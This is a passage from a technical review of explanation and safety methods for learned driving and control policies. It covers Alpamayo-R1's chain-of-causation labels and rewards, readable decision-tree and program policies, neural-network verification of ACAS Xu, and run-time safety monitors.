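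The backbone, Cosmos-Reason, is a language model that also accepts images. It converts each image into 160 tokens, the units it reads and writes, then produces the explanation one token at a time. For every token, it stores intermediate results that later computations can look up.

A smaller network, the action expert, uses these stored results to plan the path. It outputs an acceleration and a curvature for each of 64 steps of a tenth of a second, and equations of motion convert them into positions. The expert starts from random numbers and changes them gradually into a path, a method called flow matching:

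$$a_{t+\delta} = a_t + \delta\, v(a_t, o, \text{Reason})$$

Here a is the list of accelerations and curvatures, t runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the finished path), δ is the step size and v is the expert's output. In training, the expert receives mixtures of noise and a human driver's values and learns to output the driver's values minus the noise. If the driver's value was −2 and the noise was 1, the correct output is −3, and ten steps of size 0.1 move the value from 1 to −2.

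The expert can look up the stored results for both the images and the text, so the scene can influence the path without passing through the explanation. In CCW-Net, by contrast, every influence on the action goes through the concept slots. Alpamayo-R1 could brake for a pedestrian whom its text never mentions, and only experiments on the trained model can show how often it does.

Explanations also take time. On an NVIDIA RTX 6000 Pro processor, the model took 99 milliseconds per plan and spent 70 of them writing 40 tokens of text. NVIDIA gives 100 milliseconds as the typical real-time limit, so a longer explanation would have exceeded it.

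*Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (Kim, Son and colleagues, 2026) describes rival designs that connect language to motion differently. DriveVLM combines a language model's analysis of the scene with a hierarchical planner. ORION's language model produces a planning token, which a separate generative planner uses to draw the path. AutoVLA generates both its reasoning and its actions as tokens from a single model. *Alpamayo-R1* also discusses AdaThinkDrive, which writes out its reasoning only when needed, and Poutine, which won Waymo's 2025 challenge for driving from camera images.

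### How annotators label a cause

A recording contains what the driver did but not why, so NVIDIA had to add the reasons. Its researchers found that explanations in earlier datasets were often too vague to imply any action ("be cautious") or cited irrelevant facts such as sunny weather. Their own procedure ties each explanation to a decision and to things visible beforehand:

1. Rules select clips in which the driver made a clear decision, such as stopping for a light.
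2. The annotator marks a keyframe, usually half a second before the car's behaviour changes.
3. From the two seconds before the keyframe, the annotator lists whatever may have influenced the decision, such as vehicles, signs or roadworks.
4. The annotator watches the next six seconds and chooses at most one decision about speed and one about steering, from a list of 15.
5. The annotator writes an explanation that uses only the listed causes, along with any relevant route instruction or traffic rule.

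A second annotator then checks the result. One rule is to prefer the immediate cause, so if the car is not first in the queue at a red light, the explanation should cite the stopped car ahead. Both the car ahead and the light cause the stop, so the label partly reflects a convention.

People check only about a tenth of the labels. Models such as GPT-5 write the rest, prompted to look for causes in the first two seconds. The full dataset has 700,000 video segments. NVIDIA evaluated the labels by having GPT-5 answer true-or-false questions about them, on a test set of 2,000 samples. Its answers agreed with human judgements 92% of the time, and the structured labels scored 132.8% higher for causal relationships than free-form explanations. Apart from that comparison with human judgements, the evaluation relies on GPT-5 to grade a procedure in which it was also an annotator.

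Even a perfect label gives only the human driver's reason. A model trained on such labels learns to explain why a person would have braked, which may not be why the network brakes.

### Rewarding text that agrees with the path

NVIDIA first trained the model to imitate the labels and the recorded paths together. The trained model sometimes invented causes or planned a path that contradicted its text. In one example, the text correctly described stopping at a stop sign and then accelerating, but the planned path stopped halfway and never continued.

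A reinforcement learning stage addresses these faults. The model produces several explanations and paths for each scene, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The score has three parts:

- **Text.** A large reasoning model compares the explanation with the label and grades it from 0 to 5.
- **Agreement.** A program converts the path into simple manoeuvres, such as gentle braking or steering left, and compares them with the manoeuvres in the text. The reward is 1 if both speed and steering match and 0 otherwise.
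- **Path.** The model loses points for collisions, jerky motion and distance from the human driver's path.

NVIDIA tested the rewards on a version with 0.5 billion parameters. Path error is the average distance in metres between the planned and recorded paths.

| Training | Path error | Text grade | Agreement | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 2.12 | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9% |
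| Plus text reward | 2.19 | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| Plus text and agreement rewards | 1.92 | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2% |
| Plus text, agreement and safety rewards | 1.94 | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7% |

When NVIDIA rewarded only the model's explanations, they received much better grades but matched the planned paths less often. Someone who judged the model by its explanations would have thought it had improved. Adding a reward for agreement between explanation and path fixed the mismatch and also reduced the path error.

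However, the agreement reward checks the stated action but not the stated cause. Suppose the text gives a pedestrian as the reason for slowing, but the network is actually responding to the brake lights of the car in front. The path still has the car slowing down, so the agreement reward is 1. The text reward also misses the error if the human driver did slow for the pedestrian, because the label then gives the same reason. Training can therefore produce a plausible explanation that matches the action but isn't faithful to what caused it.

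### How much the text improves the driving

NVIDIA fine-tuned three versions of the same base model to measure how the text affects planning. One produces only a path, another names the simple manoeuvres first, and the third writes a chain of causation first. The table gives each version's error in metres over six seconds, for the best of six predicted paths.

| Test | Path only | Manoeuvres first | Chain of causation first |
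|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out scenes, 0.5B parameters, no route | 0.971 | 0.988 | 0.955 |
| Held-out scenes, 3B parameters, no route | 0.976 | 0.927 | 0.908 |
| Held-out scenes, 0.5B parameters, with route | 0.834 | 0.821 | 0.794 |
| Challenging scenes, 0.5B parameters, with route | 0.994 | 0.928 | 0.868 |

Models that wrote out the causes had the lowest error in every test, and the improvement was largest in the challenging scenes, as NVIDIA had predicted. But naming only the manoeuvres achieved about half of that improvement, and about 70% with the 3B model. NVIDIA did not compare these models with one fine-tuned on free-form explanations, so the rest of the improvement could come from describing the scene at all rather than from identifying causes.

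These tests use recordings, which NVIDIA says are no longer sufficient for testing models of this kind. It also ran closed-loop tests in 75 difficult simulated scenarios of 20 seconds each. The model with text left the road in 11% (± 2) of them, compared with 17% (± 3) for the path-only model. Close encounters with other road users fell from 4% (± 3) to 3% (± 2). NVIDIA reports this as a 25% reduction, but the difference is less than one scenario in 75. Excluding close encounters that were not the car's fault, the distance driven between events hardly changed, from 0.86 to 0.87 kilometres.

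The other road users in the simulator followed their recorded paths and could not react to the car. NVIDIA excluded events in which the car was more than four metres from its recorded path, because the simulated images become unreliable beyond that distance. *Alpamayo-R1* also describes urban road tests without human intervention, but gives no distance or number of runs. *Training Cars to Reason*, an outside summary, notes that NVIDIA disclosed no comparison with competing models and did not specify how close a "close encounter" is.

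### Later Alpamayo models

NVIDIA released the first open model, the 10-billion-parameter Alpamayo 1, in January 2026. Its public weights had not gone through the reinforcement learning that had improved agreement between text and path. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-1.5-10B* (2026) dates the next version to 19 March. This version went through reinforcement learning, according to NVIDIA's *Expanding the Alpamayo Open Platform for Developing Reasoning AVs*. It also has a newer backbone, follows navigation instructions, accepts different numbers of cameras and answers users' questions.

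Alpamayo 2 Super, announced in June 2026, has 32 billion parameters and takes input from cameras on all sides of the vehicle. It outputs high-level decisions, such as yielding or changing lanes, along with the path and the chain of causation. Verdict's *Nvidia rolls out 32bn-parameter Alpamayo 2 Super for robotaxis* reports that NVIDIA also released a labelling program that needs no human annotators. Another new tool, AlpaGym, trains models in closed loop.

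NVIDIA intended the first Alpamayo models mainly as teachers for smaller models that would run in the car. NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* also proposes using the large model's paths and explanations to evaluate the smaller models' output. In that case, the explanation comes from a different network than the one driving, so it has the same weakness as a surrogate model. NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026), from November, discusses reasoning models small enough to run in the car. In December, NVIDIA (2026) extended Alpamayo to robot navigation.

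### Annotators who know what happened next

An annotator who has seen the car turn left can settle for the first thing in the scene that would justify a left turn. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Deferred Exposure of Future Trajectories for Verifiable Reasoning in Autonomous Driving VLMs*, tested whether AI annotators do this. In one condition, the annotating model received the path the car later took, and in the other it had to work out a decision from the scene alone. People then rated the explanations.

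| | Future path withheld | Future path shown |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations with severe hallucinations | 29.0% | 50.0% |
| Preferred in paired comparisons | 60.5% | 24.0% |

When the path was shown, one explanation cited a mandatory-turn sign that did not exist. The raters also found these explanations less specific, less coherent and less well grounded in the scene, mainly where the causes were hard to identify. Huang and colleagues call this lower "causal faithfulness", but the raters compared the text with the scene, not with the computation that produced a driving decision.

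The experiment compared showing the whole path with showing none of it, and NVIDIA's procedure falls between the two. Its annotators list possible causes before they choose the decision. But they know from the keyframe's position that the car is about to do something, and they write the explanation after seeing what it did. For the AI annotators, which also receive the car's path, NVIDIA describes the separation only as an instruction in the prompt.

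Hiding the future completely can also leave annotators without information they need. If a driver behind a parked van could reasonably either wait or pull out, an annotator has to know which one happened to explain it. NVIDIA uses the later video to establish this. Withholding the path still left severe hallucinations in 29% of the explanations, so knowing the outcome is only part of the problem.

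Huang and colleagues' remedy is to have the model reason from the scene and commit to a decision before it receives several candidate paths. It then chooses the path that fits its decision. On 500 test scenes, the open model Qwen3-VL-8B chose the recorded path 28.1% of the time when it received the candidates from the start and 56.6% of the time when it received them after deciding.

Rewarding this model for correct choices made it much better at choosing the path, raising its accuracy to 76.4%, but the causal score of its reasoning, graded by a larger model, hardly moved, from 0.431 to 0.442. When the researchers also rewarded it for meeting a checklist of facts about each scene, the causal score rose to 0.658 and accuracy to 77.9%. The separation between path choice and causal reasoning was less clear in a second model, Qwen3.5-4B, whose causal score rose from 0.738 to 0.805 with the reward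 for correct choices alone.

### Explaining a path through roadworks

Roadworks are hard for driving models because cones and barriers override the lane markings that a model has learned to follow. In *WorkDrive*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that general models can detect the cones but tend to base their reasoning on familiar things such as traffic lights. They added chains of causation to ROADWork, a public dataset of 4,375 videos from 18 cities that previously had paths but no explanations.

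Separate vision programs first list the objects in each frame, including 45 types specific to roadworks, with their positions and rough distances. An AI annotator then uses three frames up to the keyframe and three after it to pick the driver's decision. It identifies the causes from the first three frames alone, then combines the decision and causes into a sentence without using any images. Another model grades the result, and only labels that score at least 8 out of 10 remain.

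Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on these labels reduced its path error by 9.0% compared with training on paths alone. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only agreement between the stated steering and the path reduced the error by a further 3.0%. As in Alpamayo-R1, this reward does not depend on whether the stated cause is correct.

Jiang and colleagues hide the later frames when the annotator looks for causes, so that it cannot work backwards from the outcome. But the annotator already has the decision by then, and its object list also depends on the future. The list classes objects as "on the path" or peripheral by whether they fall inside a corridor drawn around the route the car later took. If a driver steers right to avoid a barrier that closes the left lane, the barrier could fall outside the corridor and count as peripheral, even though it caused the manoeuvre. Jiang and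 colleagues point out that the trained model never receives this list. This keeps the answer out of the model's input when it is in use, but does not correct the labels it learned from.

### Which parts serve the text and which serve the path

Kim and colleagues wanted to make Alpamayo 1.5 smaller by removing parts it could do without. In the process, they measured which parts of the backbone matter for the text and which matter for the path. They imagined a multiplier α on the output of each unit u, normally equal to 1, and estimated the effect of reducing it to 0:

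$$I_u = \operatorname{mean}_c \left|\, \partial E_c / \partial \alpha_u \,\right|$$

where $E_c$ is the model's error on clip c and the mean runs over 100 clips. They calculated this importance twice for every unit, once with the error in the text and once with the error in the path.

The two rankings largely agree in the first 22 of the backbone's 36 layers and diverge after that. In the late layers, the units that matter for the text mostly process text, while those that matter for the path also process images and the car's motion. The rankings differ even for the explanation's tokens, so the backbone uses partly different units to continue a sentence and to pass its content to the action expert. The explanation's tokens still contribute to both measures, so this difference does not show that the path is independent of the explanation.

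Kim and colleagues therefore kept any unit that ranked highly for either purpose. After they removed 24.0% of all parameters, the model kept 94.0% of its score on LingoQA, a test of questions about driving scenes. The best competing methods produced models that drove about as well but lost far more of their ability to answer such questions. Removing 93.75% of the channels in the action expert's feed-forward layers hardly changed the path error on recordings.

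When Kim and colleagues removed the units that mattered least for the path, without considering the text, the explanations broke down, which a user would notice immediately. When they considered only the text, the explanations stayed intact but the model planned worse paths.

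## Readable policies, proofs and run-time monitors as alternatives to causal explanation

A driving model's text explanation can give a pedestrian as the reason for slowing down when the model's path depends on the brake lights ahead, and a reader can't tell this from the text. Because of such problems, some critics of explanation would use only policies simple enough for a person to read in full, which need no separate explanation. Others would accept an unreadable network and rely on proofs, tests and monitors for evidence of safety. Neither approach requires the policy to depend on the true causes of the right action.

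### The case for a policy that people can read

Cynthia Rudin gave the best-known argument for readable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). She argues that an explanation of a black box must be wrong in some cases, because an explanation that always agreed with the model could replace it. Rudin also rejects the assumption that a readable model must be less accurate, at least when its inputs are meaningful quantities such as speeds and distances. *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* (Paleja, Chen and colleagues, 2023) applies her argument to driving, where an explanation that holds for one decision may not hold for the next.

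The usual readable form is a decision tree. It applies a series of yes-or-no tests, each normally on one quantity (such as whether the gap is below 20 metres), and the results lead to a leaf, which gives the action. If the tree itself controls the car, its rules are exactly what the policy computes. The rules of a surrogate tree, which only approximates a network, can differ from what the network computes, and the network still controls the car.

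### Copying a neural policy into a tree

Trees are hard to train by trial and error. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, found that an earlier method could not even learn to balance a pole on a cart. Their own method, VIPER, starts from a trained neural network and uses it as a teacher:

1. Run the current policy (the network in the first round, the latest tree after that) and record the states it reaches.
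2. Label each state with the action the network would take there.
3. Draw a sample from all the states so far, favouring those in which a wrong action would cost the most.
4. Fit a new tree to the sample, and repeat.

At the end, VIPER keeps the best tree from all the rounds. Because the tree's own runs supply the states, it gets correct answers for the situations its mistakes lead to, which plain cloning does not provide. In the third step, each state s has the weight

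$$\tilde{\ell}(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s, a)$$

where V(s) is the total reward the network can expect from s onwards, and Q(s, a) is the total if it first takes action a. On an empty road, the worst action might reduce the expected reward from 100 to 99, which gives a weight of 1. With a pedestrian ahead, the worst action might reduce it to 0, which gives a weight of 100. The tree therefore uses most of its questions where they matter.

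In the Atari game Pong, VIPER needed 769 nodes (counting both questions and leaves) for a perfect score, whereas imitation without the weights needed 7,967. For HalfCheetah, the simulated runner, a tree of 9,757 nodes earned a reward of 4,014, compared with 4,189 for the network. *MAVIPER* (2022) extends the procedure to several agents acting at once, and *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) argues that VIPER's trees are still larger than their performance requires.

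Bastani and colleagues wanted decision trees mainly because a solver can check them. They demonstrated this on a simplified Pong with a wall in place of the opponent. A tree of 31 nodes played perfectly in tests, but the solver found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle moved back and forth and could miss the ball. The researchers identified which of the tree's questions caused this and added a new question at the top. The solver then proved in under five seconds that the repaired tree never loses. The original network did not lose from that position, but Bastani and colleagues could not tell whether it would lose from others.

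### Training readable trees directly

Paleja and colleagues train the tree directly by reinforcement learning, without a teacher. Their interpretable continuous control tree (ICCT) branches on ordinary questions, but each leaf contains a short linear formula instead of a fixed action, so steering or thrust can vary smoothly.

Neural networks learn by small adjustments, each of which changes the output slightly. A yes-or-no question doesn't work this way, because its answer stays the same until it suddenly flips. Researchers therefore start with a soft question,

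$$y = \sigma(\alpha(w \cdot x - b))$$

where x is the list of inputs, w their weights, b a threshold and α the steepness. The function σ turns the result into a probability of taking the "yes" branch. A soft question involves every input and is not readable. Earlier methods trained a soft tree and hardened it at the end, by keeping only the input with the largest weight and rounding the probability to yes or no. In a lane-keeping task, this lowered the average score from 464.7 to −43,526.

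An ICCT hardens its questions each time it runs, including during training, so the tree that earns the reward in training is the same one people later read. With inputs (2, 3), weights (2, 1) and a threshold of 1, it drops the second input, computes 2 × 2 − 1 = 3, and takes the "yes" branch because 3 is positive. The training algorithm updates the weights using the slope of the soft version. The leaf formulas keep only a chosen number of inputs in the same way.

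The table gives average scores (higher is better) in four simulated tasks: landing a spacecraft, keeping to a lane, and smoothing traffic on a multi-lane ring and on a figure-eight road.

| Policy | Lunar Lander | Lane keeping | Multi-lane ring | Figure-eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree copied from the large network | 184.7 | 395.2 | 1,249.4 | 1,113.8 |
| ICCT, two inputs per leaf | 258.4 | 458.5 | 1,280.4 | 1,088.6 |
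| ICCT, all inputs in every leaf | 300.5 | 476.6 | 1,248.6 | 994.1 |
| Medium network (222 to 3,266 parameters) | 288.7 | 467.9 | 1,239.5 | 1,077.7 |
| Large network (68,610 to 83,458 parameters) | 298.5 | 478.2 | 1,011.9 | 1,104.3 |

Paleja and colleagues say that their trees match neural networks or beat them, by up to 33% in driving. The 33% is the tree's lead in the multi-lane ring over the average of three networks, one of which had only 221 parameters and scored 646.4. The tree's lead over the best of the three is about 3%. Still, a tree with 205 parameters did at least as well there as networks with thousands.

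In Lunar Lander, more readable trees scored lower. Trees with eight leaves averaged 190.1 with one input per leaf, 258.4 with two and 300.5 with all eight inputs. Paleja and colleagues print a one-input tree as an example of readability, but trees of that type fell just short, on average, of the score of 200 above which a landing counts as successful.

They also simulated a stretch of the I-94 highway in Michigan. In ten test runs, a tree with four leaves and two inputs per leaf had no collisions, hard braking or unsafe lane changes. A network with 71,426 parameters had one collision, two hard brakes and three unsafe lane changes. But a small tree is not necessarily safe. A four-leaf tree with one input per leaf made 30 unsafe lane changes, more than any other policy in the comparison.

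### How large a tree people can read

A tree with 769 nodes has 385 leaves. If it is well balanced, a patient reader can trace one decision through about nine questions, but understanding the whole policy means taking in 385 rules. The HalfCheetah tree has 4,879 rules. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes the same distinction. It does not count deep trees as interpretable because people cannot work through them themselves, even though the rules that led to an action can always be listed.

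There is no accepted cut-off for how large a tree can be before it stops being understandable. The two-input ICCTs in the table have 8 or 16 leaves, and participants in a 34-person survey worked out the outputs of such trees more accurately and quickly than those of a network. A tree with a few hundred leaves is probably too large to understand as a whole, but these studies did not test the sizes in between.

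The formulas in the leaves matter too. One leaf of the printed Lunar Lander tree sets the side engines to 9.8 times the tilt angle minus 0.5 when the left leg is off the ground, the horizontal velocity is above −0.07 and the craft is rotating in the positive direction. A reader can calculate this setting but can't learn from the tree why the coefficient is 9.8.

### Policies as short programs

A decision tree cannot express "keep walking until you reach a wall", because it has no loops. Trivedi, Zhang and colleagues therefore searched for programs with loops and conditions to control an agent in a small grid world (*Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies*, 2021). They first trained a network on 35,000 random programs, so that programs with similar behaviour had similar numerical codes. For each new task, they searched those codes for the program with the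 highest reward. People could then edit the programs to improve them.

Language models make it possible to search for programs in an ordinary programming language. Bosio and Mueller (2024), in *Synthesizing Interpretable Control Policies through Large Language Model Guided Search*, gave a 15-billion-parameter model two earlier control programs in Python and asked for a better one. They ran each new program in a simulator and used the high-scoring ones in later requests. One search produced about 10,000 programs and took around ten hours on a single graphics processor. The finished controller is the winning program and does not use the language model.

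For a pendulum whose motor is too weak to lift it directly, the best program was

$$u = \begin{cases} -5\,\theta - 0.9\,\dot{\theta} & \text{if } |\theta| < 0.5 \\ \operatorname{sgn}(\dot{\theta}) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where θ is the angle from upright, $\dot{\theta}$ its rate of change and u the motor command. Far from upright, the motor pushes in whichever direction the pendulum is already moving, so each swing goes higher. Near the top, it pushes against both the tilt and the motion.

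Even a policy of a few lines is easy to misread. The first line of Bosio and Mueller's own formula has +5θ, which by their equation of motion would push the pendulum away from upright. The program computes the angle with its sign reversed, and they apparently dropped the minus sign when they turned the code into mathematics.

Their second task was to catch a ball on a string in a cup. The program had eight inputs and was harder to follow. Some of its conditions could never apply because they tested for positions the cup cannot reach. While watching the simulation, the researchers noticed that the ball often hit the side of the cup, so they added a rule that lowers the cup slightly when the ball is well above it. Misses were significantly less common across 10,000 trials with the new rule. The experiments show that people can improve such a program, but Bosio and Mueller did not compare either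 program with a neural policy to measure how much performance it gives up.

### A readable rule can depend on the wrong variable

"Brake if the light is on" is a decision tree with a single test. Anyone can read it, yet a car that follows it never starts to brake. VIPER would not necessarily correct this rule. If the teacher network brakes in response to the light, its labels will reflect that, and the tree that fits them best will also test the light.

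Reading a rule helps only if the reader also knows how the light works. A reader of the better-fitting rule, "brake if the light is on and the detector reports a pedestrian", could easily take the light for a harmless second check, because nothing in the rule indicates that the light shows the previous brake command. Conversely, a large network might brake only for pedestrians, but nobody could establish that by reading its weights.

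Supporters of readable policies have a good answer to the first case. The light is at least visible in the rule, so an engineer who doubts that it belongs there can delete the question about it and test the result. With a network, she would have to suspect the light before she could design a test for it.

Readable policies also tend to start from a short list of inputs that people have chosen, such as gaps and speeds. When people leave the dashboard light off that list, they build their knowledge of causes into the policy before training begins. But on a real road, the system has to compute gaps and speeds from camera images, usually with a neural network that nobody can read.

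### Evidence of safety without an explanation

Maya Krishnan argues on philosophical grounds for doing without readability in *Against Interpretability* (2020). Her first argument is that "interpretable" has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, so nobody can say whether a given technical property makes an algorithm interpretable. Research on control policies supports her, since it has measured interpretability by the number of leaves, the number of inputs and the behaviour of single neurons.

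Krishnan's second argument is that people want interpretability for the sake of something else, such as a justified decision or freedom from discrimination. Treating interpretability as the problem to solve hides any other ways to achieve those ends. She writes about classification algorithms, but the argument applies easily to control. If the aim is to keep two aircraft from colliding, the relevant evidence is about collisions, whether or not anyone understands the controller.

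### What a solver proved about ACAS Xu

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that advises when to turn. Its developers used a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory in certified aircraft hardware. As a possible replacement, they trained 45 small neural networks that take up less than 3 megabytes.

The system uses seven quantities: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), its direction, its heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. There is one network for each combination of the last two, so each network has five inputs. Each network scores five advisories, which are "clear of conflict" and weak or strong turns to the left or right, and the system chooses the one with the lowest score. Earlier tests had covered 1.5 million simulated encounters, but the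 inputs vary continuously, so tests cannot cover every possible encounter.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presents a solver that can prove properties of neural networks. Each network tested contains 300 ReLUs, units that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. If every ReLU were fixed as on or off, the network would be a set of linear equations, which standard methods solve easily. But 300 ReLUs have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ on-off combinations, and in general the problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every case quickly. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) identifies the growth in combinations with network size as the main obstacle for solvers.

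Reluplex delays deciding whether each ReLU is on or off. It lets a ReLU's output temporarily mismatch its input, then repairs the mismatch. Suppose the question is whether some input between 0 and 1 makes a tiny network output at least 0.5. The solver starts with every value at zero and raises the output to 0.5. A ReLU's output then no longer matches its input, so the solver raises that ReLU's input to 0.5 and then raises the network's input. All the values are now consistent, so the solver has found a suitable input without trying any combinations of on and off. It splits a ReLU into its two cases only after repairing it five times.

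To prove a property, Reluplex searches for an input that violates it. If none exists, the property holds for every input in the stated range. The table lists the main results.

| Property | Networks tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 |
| Similar conditions: "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | 36 | Proved for 1, refuted for 35 |
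| Intruder directly ahead: never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 each | Proved |
| Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Proved |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | No answer |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | Refuted |

Three further properties, each checked for one network, also held. The last refutation in the table exposed a real fault, in which the network disagreed with the lookup table on an input, and the developers planned to retrain the network. The 35 refutations in the second row turned out to be acceptable because the property had not allowed for the networks' strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory.

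The proofs have two limitations. The solver rounds its calculations for speed, and Katz and colleagues say that their safeguards against rounding errors are not a guarantee. More importantly, each property concerns a single advisory, whereas a collision results from a sequence of them. Katz and colleagues left open whether following the advice prevents collisions.

A later analysis, *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022), found that it does not always do so. In one encounter that the paper traces, an intruder approaches from behind. The networks advise turning right for twelve steps in a row, first weakly and then strongly, while the distance shrinks from about 4,200 feet to under 1,800. The result applies to an early prototype, but it shows that proofs about single decisions do not prove that the whole flight is safe.

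### How large a network verifiers can handle

Developers of verifiers now compare their tools in an annual competition on standard problems and hardware. The 2022 competition already included an image classifier with about 138 million parameters. In 2025, eight teams took part, with 16 regular and 9 extended sets of problems (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 competition again compared scalability and speed (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) adapts the 2017 Reluplex method to convolutional networks.

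Verifiers have no single limit on network size, because the difficulty depends heavily on the question. For one ACAS Xu input point, Reluplex took 6 seconds to prove that changing each input value by up to 0.01 could not alter the advisory. For changes of up to 0.1, it took 14,560 seconds, or about four hours, on the same network. A verifier may therefore fail on a broad question about a small controller even if it can answer a narrow one about a very large classifier.

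Closed-loop questions are broader still, because they cover every state that a sequence of actions can reach. An ACAS Xu network has roughly 13,000 parameters, and the first open Alpamayo driving model has about 750,000 times as many. Proving that a car driven by such a model never hits a pedestrian is far beyond what these results show to be possible.

Readable policies are much easier to verify than neural networks. A robustness check on VIPER's Pong tree took under three seconds per state. On a neural network with the same inputs, Reluplex took between 12 and 649 seconds for four of the states and had not finished the fifth after an hour. For an ICCT, verification time grows only in proportion to the number of nodes and inputs. Each leaf covers a box of inputs, and a linear formula has its largest value at a corner of the box. If a leaf covers gaps of 0 to 5 metres and speeds of 0 to 20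 metres per second, and sets acceleration to 0.3 × gap − 0.1 × speed, the highest acceleration it can command is 1.5, at a gap of 5 and a speed of 0.

### Monitors that hand over to a trusted controller

Engineers can also leave the network unverified and prove properties of a simpler system around it. According to *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026), policies trained by model-free reinforcement learning, which uses no model of how the machine moves, have no intrinsic guarantee of stability or safety. A run-time monitor supplies the guarantee from outside. It checks the machine's state many times a second and, if the situation is about to become unrecoverable, hands control to a simple controller that engineers trust.

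Suppose a learned policy flies a drone towards a wall at 10 metres per second. The drone can accelerate or brake at 5 metres per second squared, and the monitor checks every tenth of a second. Before the next check, the drone could reach 10.5 metres per second and cover 1.025 metres. Braking from that speed takes another 10.5² / (2 × 5) = 11.025 metres. The monitor must therefore take over as soon as the wall is less than 12.05 metres away. If the drone starts far enough from the wall and its brakes and distance sensor work as assumed, it cannot hit the wall, whatever the policy outputs and however many parameters it has.

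US Air Force F-16s have carried a system of this kind since 2014. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System repeatedly predicts the path of an emergency recovery and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If waiting longer would bring that path too close to the ground, the system rolls the wings level, pulls the aircraft up and then returns control to the pilot. The untrusted controller here is a human pilot, who may have lost consciousness in a tight turn, but it could also be a neural network. The system needs data on the aircraft's position, speed and surroundings, but it doesn't need an explanation of why the pilot did not pull up.

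A monitor of this kind can be a nuisance if it takes over too early. A safety filter is a less intrusive version that leaves the policy in control and changes a dangerous command only as much as necessary. Schoellig and colleagues include safety filters among the tools that give model-based reinforcement learning its guarantees.

### What a proof leaves out

Researchers who favour causal policies reply that a proof covers only the properties and input ranges that someone wrote down. The ACAS Xu inputs describe one intruder, so no proof about those networks covers an encounter with two. People also write down the wrong properties, as the 35 acceptable refutations show. Testing has the same weakness. In VIPER's pole-balancing experiment, both the network and its tree earned a perfect reward because the reward only required the pole not to fall. Neither was stable in the engineering sense, which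 requires the pole to settle upright.

The problem is worse for a policy that steers by camera. An engineer can write "intruder closer than a mile" as a range of numbers, but nobody can write "a pedestrian is ahead" as a range of pixel values. Someone who understood what the policy depends on would at least know which properties to check. In the brake-light case, the property to check is whether the car brakes for a pedestrian when the light is off, and an engineer who has never thought about the light has no reason to specify it.

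Those who rely on proofs can answer that causal explanations have narrower coverage. An experiment that edits fifty scenes shows what the policy does in similar scenes, whereas a proof covers all of the infinitely many inputs in a stated range. The proof doesn't apply outside that range, but a monitor can check whether the current inputs lie within it and hand over control if they do not. Engineers also don't have to list the policy's possible faults to use a monitor. The drone's monitor, for example, works equally well whether the policy has learned to follow tree trunks, shadows or the colour red. Engineers do have to list the hazards, but that list is usually much shorter.

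This answer is convincing for terrain, walls and other aircraft, which a monitor can locate with maps, range sensors and radio. It is weaker for a car in a city, where a monitor that brakes for pedestrians has to recognise them. If it does so with a network trained on recordings, that network may also have learned a shortcut. A fallback controller must also have a safe action available. The drone can stop in the air, but a car that brakes hard on a motorway because its monitor has misclassified a shadow as a person endangers the car behind.

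## Can the right causes be learned from recordings?

Researchers who favour causal policies want training to keep a policy from learning shortcuts, but plain imitation learning learns only from recordings. It can still find the right causes if the recordings include everything the driver responded to, in enough different combinations. If a cause is missing from the recordings, more of the same kind may not help.

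### Three graphs that fit the same recording

Suppose a car's log covers 1,000 approaches to a pedestrian crossing. It records whether a pedestrian stepped out (P), whether the driver slowed (D) and whether an oncoming car slowed (O). The driver slowed in half of the approaches. A pedestrian stepped out in 90% of the approaches in which the driver slowed and in 10% of the others. An oncoming car slowed in 80% of the approaches in which the driver slowed and in 20% of the others. P and O are unrelated among the approaches in which the driver slowed, and also among those in which the driver didn't.

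The pedestrian may have stepped out first, so that the driver slowed and the oncoming driver followed his example (P → D → O). Or the driver may have slowed first, and the other two responded to him (P ← D → O). Or the oncoming car slowed, the driver did likewise, and the pedestrian took the chance to cross (O → D → P). All three graphs can produce exactly the same percentages in the log, but they differ about what would happen under intervention:

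| Graph | Driver slows when a pedestrian steps out, in the log | Driver slows under do(pedestrian steps out) | Driver slows under do(oncoming car slows) |
|---|---|---|---|
| P → D → O | 90% | 90% | 50% |
| P ← D → O | 90% | 50% | 50% |
| O → D → P | 90% | 50% | 80% |

The log does rule out some graphs. For example, if P and O were independent causes of D, they would be unrelated over the whole log but related among approaches in which the driver did the same thing. The log shows the reverse. Precise times would also help, because causes come before effects. But a driver may slow when a pedestrian glances at the road, and the log would then record the slowing before the pedestrian's step.

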